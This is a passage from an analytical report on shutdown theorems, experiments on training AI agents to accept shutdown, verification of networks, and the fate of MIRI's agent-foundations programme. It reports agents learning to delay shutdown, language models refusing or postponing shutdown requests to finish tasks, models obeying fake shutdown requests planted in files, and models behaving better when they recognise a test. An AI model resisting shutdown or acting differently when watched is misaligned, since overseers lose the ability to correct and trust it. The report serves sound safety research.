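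The theorem assumes that values are assigned by shuffling, which real networks don't do. A model that has learned to stop when asked during coding tasks may well stop when asked during other work. The theorem also assumes that the network has learned a goal at all. Even so, the theorem shows that a perfect training record is compatible with many goals that would make an agent resist shutdown.

An older group of theorems concerns agents that follow the best possible policy for a given reward. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, these theorems represent shutdown as a state with no exit. Entering it means giving up all other options, so it is worthwhile only under a very particular reward function. But developers do choose very particular reward functions, and training may not find the best policy. The theorems are a reason to test for resistance to shutdown, but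 developers can't use them to estimate how likely their own networks are to resist.

### Small average errors and rare decisions

Suppose a network has learned Nayebi's total score perfectly except in one situation in a million, where it overrates acting without approval by 100 points. The mean squared error is

100² / 1,000,000 = 0.01

which looks excellent. With the example weights given earlier, however, the true score can vary by at most 91 points, so in that one situation the agent acts without approval. Nayebi describes the task of avoiding such errors as the standard machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation. It is a standard problem, but developers have no general solution to it.

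A failure rate that sounds tiny can still produce many failures. If an agent makes the wrong choice in one decision in a million, and its copies make ten million decisions, the expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1 percent would require a failure rate of about one in a billion.

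Most failures might be harmless, but failures are probably more likely in situations where the agent could do irreversible damage. If they were equally likely everywhere, and only one situation in a thousand allowed such damage, we would expect 0.01 dangerous failures instead of ten. But a network is most likely to make mistakes in situations unlike its training, and a real chance to escape human control is probably one of those. Copies of a model also share their weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail at once.

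Testing can't easily find failures this rare. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a failure. For one in a billion, it would need about three billion.

How close a network has to be also depends on the decision. In the off-switch example from earlier, waiting for the person was worth 8 and acting at once was worth 4, so a network that misjudged each value by less than 2 would still wait. When the robot was 99 percent sure that its action was good, waiting was worth 9.9 and acting 9.7, so errors of just over 0.1 could reverse the choice. As an agent becomes more confident, smaller errors are enough to break the guarantee.

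### Training agents not to care when they shut down

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training can produce an assumed property. The aim was to train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. In the paper, an agent counts as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. The target behaviour is therefore to choose a length at random, then do as well as possible in the time available.

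Their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, an agent was shut down after four steps unless it entered a square that delayed shutdown by four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents rewarded only for collecting coins learned to delay shutdown almost every time.

The experimenters then grouped the runs into sets of 64 and gave the agent no memory of earlier runs. They reduced its reward for choosing a length it had already chosen often:

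reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

λ is 0.9, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the set, i is the current run's position in the set, and k is the number of lengths available. c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose the agent has chosen two long runs and is starting its third run. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9¹ = 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. An agent that could remember its choices would alternate, but this one can't, so it does best by choosing at random.

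Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy maximising this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each. The agents they trained came close, delaying shutdown about half the time, as the proof about the best policy would predict. But these agents stored their policies in a table, with a separate entry for each situation, so the experiment couldn't show how the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

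A 2017 experiment shows how an agent can behave when its learning algorithm falls outside a theorem's assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong had argued in 2016 that some algorithms, such as Q-learning, can produce agents that accept interruption. Leike and colleagues then trained two agents in a grid environment. The one trained with Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, allowed shutdown as predicted, but the one trained with A2C, a different kind of algorithm, learned to resist it.

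Cullen and colleagues moved from tables to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 new ones. They scored how randomly each network chose the length of its run, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing two lengths equally often. Networks trained with the modified reward scored about 0.75, roughly the score for choosing one length 79 percent of the time. Networks trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. Those with the modified reward also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the coins available to them, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. That measure counts only the coins an agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so it ignores any it lost by stopping early.

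In a later version of the study, posted on LessWrong, Cullen and colleagues trained two language models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. The models picked between good and bad options in short and long runs. On new kinds of task, both models then split their choices almost exactly evenly between the best short and best long options.

The more important test used 500 questions of a kind absent from the models' training. In each, the model could make an early shutdown less likely. Doing so raised its expected score overall but lowered its expected score for every possible shutdown time. An agent that maximised its expected score would always choose this option, and a neutral agent never would.

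| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of questions where paying was the most likely answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging for Thornley's proposal, because the models moved in the predicted direction even though the training questions involved no uncertainty about when shutdown would come. But the theorem is about an agent that never pays. If the trained Qwen model had ten such opportunities and paid with a probability of 0.3 each time, it would pay at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. If it always gave its most likely answer, that probability would be about 6 percent. So how closely the model fits the theorem depends heavily on how it samples its answers, which a company can change after training.

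Further tests suggest that the two models learned different rules. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score for every length and was close to indifferent when doing so left its score unchanged, much as a neutral agent would be. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this raised its score for every length, so it may have learned something more like "leave shutdown alone". Both rules lead to the same answers on the main test, so an auditor could not have used that test alone to determine which one a model had learned.

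Thornley hypothesizes that this property is easier to train reliably than good values are, because the rule is simple and developers can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this by comparing the property with others. In the discussion below their post, one commenter conceded that the property alone gives no guarantee about an agent that creates other agents, but argued that exact copies would at least be neutral too. All of these tests also used small models that answered short questions or moved around small grids, which is far from an agent with access to a company's servers.

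### How current models respond to shutdown requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested much more capable models that had no special training of this kind. They took records of AI agents doing software work, cut each off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The records came from 50 tasks in each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from 50 sessions with real developers. With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, this came to 63,000 tests.

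The model could stop, postpone shutdown, refuse, or ask a controller to check the request's digital signature. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developer sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of tests in any setting. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

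In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
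|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The shutdown theorems assume that the agent can tell whether someone has pressed the button, but a language model receives a request to stop as text that might come from its operator or from an attacker. Without a signature check, models that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests and almost a quarter of the real ones. Fable 5's weights were the same with and without the check, so a proof about the weights alone could not have settled whether it would stop.

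Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of them came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, models gave no reason for about half of the failures. Even when a model gave a reason, it may not have been what caused the behaviour.

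Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires an agent to shut down with probability 1. These models don't meet it, though some come close in this test. If a model never failed in one benchmark's 3,000 tests, and the tests were independent, its failure rate would be below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the tests used only 50 tasks, so the evidence is weaker than that, and even a bound of 0.1 percent is a thousand times higher than one in a million.

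The experiment measured only whether a model stops when asked. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing assigned tasks, and a model with a hidden goal of its own might behave differently. As in the experiments Thorstad reviews, the models had little to lose by stopping, and no catastrophe was near.

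Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation, averaging about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks, 0.79 for the developer sessions and 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Tests built from real sessions are therefore harder to recognise, and a company could keep making new ones before each resumption decision.

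### Proving things about the network itself

A developer can prove something about the trained weights directly instead of comparing its network with an ideal agent. Many networks consist largely of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is in one of two states. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, which the verifier can analyse completely. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

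In a 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, by ruling out huge numbers of combinations together. Later verifiers have handled image networks with millions of weights, and a 2022 competition included one with 138 million. Those proofs typically cover small changes to one picture, such as whether altering a few pixels could change the label, rather than every input the network might receive.

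Guarantees are harder to prove for language models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers. With 64 possible numbers there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs, so a computer can check them all. The researchers used their understanding of how the networks worked to write shorter proofs, but the shorter proofs usually guaranteed lower accuracy. The small irregularities that an explanation leaves out add up, and a proof has to allow for the worst case of each.

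Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would have to write a safety specification for the model's behaviour. Three research programmes aim to establish properties of trained networks without checking every case.

**Heuristic explanations.** The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, works on arguments that lack the certainty of proofs but might be practical for large networks. A heuristic explanation supports an estimate of how a network behaves, and further arguments can revise that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves only when two internal signals are both active, and each is active in one case in a thousand. If the signals are independent, the estimated chance of misbehavior is one in a million, even if no test has found both active at once. An argument that the same event triggers both would raise the estimate to as much as one in a thousand.

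The approach relies on what ARC calls a no-coincidence principle, the idea that if a network has a very surprising regularity, there is a reason for it that someone could write down and check. In 2025 ARC stated a precise version of the principle as a conjecture about random circuits. Proving the conjecture would not show that anyone could find such reasons for a large trained network.

Experiments have so far used small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. In early 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights each. ARC presented it as a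 challenge to researchers because even some models this small were hard to explain fully.

**Singular learning theory.** This theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses the problem that many settings of the weights fit the training data. It predicts which kinds of solution learning will favour. For n training examples, it ranks solutions approximately by

n × L + λ × ln n

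where a lower total is better. L is the average loss, and λ (here called the learning coefficient) is lower when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.011 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.010 and λ = 100. With 100,000 examples, the totals are about 1,215 and 2,151, so learning favours the simple solution. With 10 million, they are about 110,161 and 101,612, and the complex solution wins. The change comes at around 1.3 million examples.

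If the simple solution is "stop when asked" and the complex one is "stop when asked unless nobody would notice", a model could be safe for much of its training and then become unsafe. Hoogland and colleagues, in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), estimated the learning coefficient while small transformers trained, and found that it changed in stages that matched changes in what the models could do. But the formula describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the weights, while companies train models by taking small steps from one setting to the next, so applying the theory to real training requires a further assumption. Researchers would also have to work out which solutions are safe.

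**Debate.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) training two AI systems to argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a list of a million numbers. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves, at least one of which must also be false, and then does the same with that half. After 20 rounds, one number is left, and the judge can check it. The paper proved that with ideal play, a judge who can check only simple steps can reach correct answers to questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

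A dishonest debater might instead give a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2025 with a version of debate in which one system makes claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, but training might not find them if a model deliberately avoided trying some of its options.

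*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists what would have to be true for such training to justify using a model. The model must have become good at debate, that skill must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The last condition matters most for rare decisions. A mostly honest model may be good enough as a research assistant that makes thousands of small contributions, since people can correct the occasional bad one, but not as a system that could cause a catastrophe with one lie.

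### How much researchers can read from the weights

Several of these approaches would go further if researchers could explain what a network's weights do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce their behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, and the team has had more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools for monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

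The change is partly due to urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less about how it reached a decision. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

The interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises its findings that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised the loss by only 2.9 percent, and that most neurons had a single recognisable role. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' unpublished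 designs. The 2.9 percent is also an average, so the removed activations could still matter a great deal in rare situations.

Even a plausible explanation may be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An auditor told that a model contains a "deference score" should therefore ask whether the same method would find one in an untrained network.

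### Ideal agents and language models

Critics of the shutdown theorems argue that ideal agents are the wrong model for language models. A language model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, which a stable utility function over outcomes wouldn't predict. The experiment by Cullen and colleagues gives a rough measure of how far language models are from ideal agents. Before the special training, paying to influence shutdown was the most likely answer on 59 percent of the questions for Qwen and 53 percent for Llama. An agent that maximised its expected score would have paid every time.

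Thorstad makes a related objection to the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. An agent may have many goals. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to it and respecting its user's wishes is worth 5. Resisting a shutdown the user wants would help it finish the task but lose more value than it gained. So whether self-preservation serves the agent's goals overall depends on what they are and how much each matters, and the general argument specifies neither.

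Defenders can reply that training will bring more capable systems closer to the ideal. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards whatever gets the task done, and an agent that wastes resources or works against itself scores lower. In the grid experiments, agents trained with ordinary rewards learned to delay shutdown almost every time, though nobody intended it. Physicists also learn a lot from models of frictionless surfaces, and the models' predictions improve as real surfaces get smoother.

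The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models resist shutdown more. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, the three most capable models resisted most. In ShutdownMod, with a signature check available, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 almost always stopped, while Qwen, a much smaller model, had the highest failure rate on Terminal-Bench. Companies may train their best models more carefully to obey, in which case the results reflect that training more than capability.

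Even if the defenders are right, their argument supports applying the discouraging theorems more than the reassuring ones. A network that came to resemble an ideal maximiser would be more likely to have the incentives that Soares and colleagues described, but the resemblance would not show that it maximised Nayebi's five scores. The trend could even undermine Thornley's proposal, which depends on a gap in the network's preferences, because the classical ideal has complete preferences. If capability training tends to fill such gaps, a developer could install the right one and lose it later. A company that relied on the gap when deciding whether to resume would need to show that the gap survives the kind of training it plans to restart.

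## What agent-foundations researchers concluded about their own programme

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent more than a decade looking for a theory that would justify confidence in an AI system more capable than its designers. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and people often say its theoretical programme failed. That could mean that the problems are insoluble, that the approach was wrong, or that time ran out. Which of these is true matters for a pause, since a pause would mainly provide more time.

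### What the programme set out to do

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that even extensive testing of a smarter-than-human system would not be enough without a formal understanding of what problem the system solves and why it can be expected to solve it. Explaining why a particular system works would have to wait until someone had built it, but mathematicians could start defining the problem at once.

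Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for intelligence in general, and they named six problems:

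- *Realistic world-models:* how should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself?
- *Decision theory:* how should it work out what would happen if it did something that it won't in fact do?
- *Logical uncertainty:* how confident should it be in a mathematical statement that it hasn't had time to prove or refute?
- *Vingean reflection* (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how can it trust a successor whose actions it isn't clever enough to predict?
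- *Corrigibility:* how can it reason as if its own design might be flawed, and so accept correction?
- *Value learning:* how can it learn what people want?

MIRI named this agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a newer one on machine learning, according to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Whether a safety proof would outlast the system it was about depends partly on whether that system can trust its successor. An agent that relies on formal proof can't show that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. It would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can do. Soares and Fallenstein reported only partial solutions, in toy models.

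### Agents that are part of their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, restated many of these problems as consequences of one fact, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Standard theory treats an agent like a video game player, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. It is also made of parts that can change, and it can reason about itself.

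Reasoning about oneself causes trouble even in simple cases. Suppose an agent can take a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice pays. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 pays more, and otherwise takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5.

To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

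1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
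6. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step is valid, yet the agent would have received 10 dollars if it had taken the 10. Companies don't build agents that choose this way, but the example shows that a natural way of defining "what would happen if I did this" fails for an agent that knows its own program. The shutdown theorems avoid the difficulty by taking the agent's options and their consequences as given.

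### Logical induction

The programme's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10 percent. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and the theory assumes that an ideal reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

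*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means a price of 30 cents. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits at these prices.

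Suppose a reasoner always buys shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" for 30 cents, and each share pays one dollar if the claim is true. A trader who sells it one share for each of 1,000 digits collects 300 dollars and pays out about 100, and the profit of about 200 dollars keeps growing with more digits. If no fast method predicts the digits, the reasoner can avoid these growing losses only by moving its price toward 10 cents.

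Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. They proved that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, that it often learns mathematical patterns long before it could check each case, and that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. The last property is a step towards the kind of self-trust that Gödel's theorem rules out for purely formal reasoners.

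The algorithm was a real advance on a problem from the agenda, but the researchers called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees hold only eventually or in the limit, so an auditor could not use them to judge what a model will do in its first month.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, reviewed the programme in 2016 while considering whether to fund MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and consulted four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

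Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the agenda. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on formal proof. Overall, the five results struck the advisers as what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

Open Philanthropy also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

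This is better evidence about those five results than about the whole programme. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about self-reference, so corrigibility and decision theory were hardly represented. Logical induction was among the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so none of the eight academics reviewed it. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

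The review is evidence that the approach was wrong, at least for AI built by deep learning, but not that the problems are insoluble. The companies now deciding whether to resume all rely on deep learning, so the advisers' doubt about the work's relevance matters more today than their low opinion of the papers.

### What "largely failed" meant in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that a research project MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project was separate from agent foundations, although some readers take his remark as a verdict on that agenda. When MIRI announced its new research directions in 2017, it said it was "also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda".

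The 2017 project, which was mostly secret, aimed to find practical foundations for advanced AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of training a network by adjusting its weights in small steps. If it had succeeded, developers might have had a system whose thinking was transparent by design, rather than a trained network they had to interpret afterwards.

Soares used "largely failed" to mean that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was too slow, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. MIRI reported in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that the project had made less concrete progress than expected and that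 it was scaling the project back. Soares and many colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory.

So the statement gives some support to all three meanings of failure, but only for the 2017 project. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of foundational theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its world. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns agents whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world.

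Roughly, an infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose it knows only that a pump has a 1 to 20 percent chance of failing. Running the pump is worth 10 if it works and −50 if it fails, and leaving it off is worth 0. Running it has an expected value of 9.4 if the chance of failure is 1 percent, but −2 if the chance is 20 percent, so the agent leaves it off. This allows for more ignorance than a single estimate does, but somebody still has to choose a range that contains the true probability. A pathway to harm missing from the world model would still be a problem if the set of probabilities didn't account for it either.

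The failure of the 2017 project still makes it harder for a theorem to justify resuming development. A new kind of AI, built to fit a theory, would have avoided the difficulty of connecting proofs to trained networks. Without one, the proofs have to apply to the networks that companies train.

### The turn to policy in 2024

In January 2024, MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A few months earlier, it had polled most of its researchers, whose median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away.

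MIRI made the change mainly for lack of time, but also because it thought most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or on approaches that assumed those difficulties away. A halt that only gave the same researchers more years for the same work would not address that complaint.

Soares and Yudkowsky went further, believing that people shouldn't try to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence, according to a footnote in the update. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. MIRI added that regulators might find it hard to tell when more capable AI had become safe to build, whereas success at enhancing people would be easier to recognise.

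One staff member disagreed in another footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Developing such frameworks would be a more modest use of the mathematics than proving a system safe, but regulators could use them sooner.

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes", but MIRI praised the team's "stellar work". Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Demski was getting back to research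 after more than a month without a job.

MIRI gave the slow pace of the work as its reason for parting with the team, and didn't say that the theory was mistaken. But progress would also be slow if the approach were poor.

### What each kind of failure implies for a pause

If lack of time was the problem, the pauses of 2026 were far too short to help. MIRI worked on agent foundations for about 11 years. OpenAI's pause lasted about two weeks or less, and Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks. Finke's proposed five-year limit on training would last less than half as long as MIRI's work did.

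The number of researchers also matters. MIRI's whole budget in 2016 was about 2 million dollars, and Soares told Open Philanthropy that 3 to 4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers. A government that took the problem seriously could employ hundreds. Hiring that many might speed up the work, as might AI systems that prove theorems, but researchers often can't start on one idea until someone has worked out the one before it.

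*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, considers stopping frontier AI development for more than a decade to allow time for research of this kind. The case for stopping would have to be clear enough to deter outsiders from continuing development. Research would also have to continue without filling up with worthless work, and people would have to check it wherever possible. MIRI was calling for a halt when it stopped employing people on its team who might have used the time, so continued research cannot be taken for granted.

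If the approach was wrong, a pause helps only if people use it to try something else. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The commenter thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. So few attempts can't show that a problem is hopeless, but people remember the sudden successes in science, so examples like the ether are a poor guide to how often hard problems are solved within a decade.

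If the problems are insoluble, waiting for a solution is pointless, though a pause might still have other uses. None of the verdicts on MIRI's programme establishes that they are insoluble. Soares and Yudkowsky come closest, with their view that people as they are now shouldn't attempt to solve them. On that view, a pause would have to last long enough to enhance human intelligence and then for the enhanced people to do the research.

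These explanations can lead to very different expectations of the same pause. Suppose two people agree on how likely a ten-year pause is to produce a usable theory under each explanation, but disagree about which explanation is right:

| Why the programme fell short | Chance of a usable theory after ten years | First person's belief | Second person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problems are insoluble for people today | 0% | 20% | 60% |
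| The approach was wrong | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| There was too little time | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The first person puts the probability of a usable theory at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 23 percent, and the second at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but MIRI's record is too ambiguous to rule out either person's beliefs. Even the first person, who is more optimistic, thinks the ten years will probably end without a usable theory, so a pause that could end only once one existed would probably have to last longer.

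### Defenders and critics today

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, still defends the work. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that both MIRI and Christiano implicitly treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. He is excited about using agent foundations to align neural networks that companies build without that understanding. If that is possible, the Open Philanthropy advisers were too quick to tie the theory's value to how AI would be built. But aligning networks this way remains a hope until someone shows how to find the theory's agents, goals or beliefs in a network's weights.

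In the comments on an earlier post in Ngo's series, one critic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a physics-like theory, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. The critic thought studying human intelligence would be more useful. If the critic is right, the programme would have failed even with more time. One reply was that physics and biology also looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin, and another was that only a few people have come close to trying. The critic's claim is hard to test because a subject that nobody understands yet looks much like one that has no simple theory.

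One defender in the same discussion compared the hoped-for theory to expected utility theory, which changed the way many people think about decisions. Most people don't expect a theory that powerful, but the defender argued that leading researchers in the field do, and that they can see most clearly how it might be reached. These researchers are also the most likely to be optimistic, since they chose to work on it. Expected utility theory, though powerful, also leaves much undecided. It helped mathematicians state the shutdown problem precisely, but it doesn't settle whether a particular trained network will shut down.

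Another participant, whose early work contributed to a theorem about cooperation between programs, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are building now. This person loves the subject as mathematics and philosophy but didn't want to oversell it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is also deeply sceptical of abstract work on decision theory. The 2026 LessWrong post on a decade-long stop complains more specifically that theorists gave their agents too much computing power and let them read each other's code. Real agents must choose quickly with limited computation, so some of the paradoxes may never arise for them.

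That complaint applies better to the agent choosing between two banknotes than to the whole agenda. Logical induction was an attempt to describe reasoners that haven't had time to work everything out, and embedded agency starts from the fact that an agent is smaller than its world. The theorists knew their ideal agents were unrealistic, but a more realistic theory proved very hard to find.

Some people who continue the work have more limited aims than its critics assume. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes using proofs to understand how systems behave, without aiming for anything like provably safe AI. Even complete success on this agenda would therefore not produce a theorem that could by itself justify ending a pause. The researcher who wrote it also thinks an additional person would generally do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining the field.

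The field also has to settle its definitions before it can prove the theorems it needs. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that a major obstacle in studying logical uncertainty was not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, an essay by someone in the field, makes a similar point about agents, that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Until they agree, it would be hard to draw up the list of mathematical problems that Finke suggests for a treaty.

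## Whether AI-written proofs remove the bottleneck

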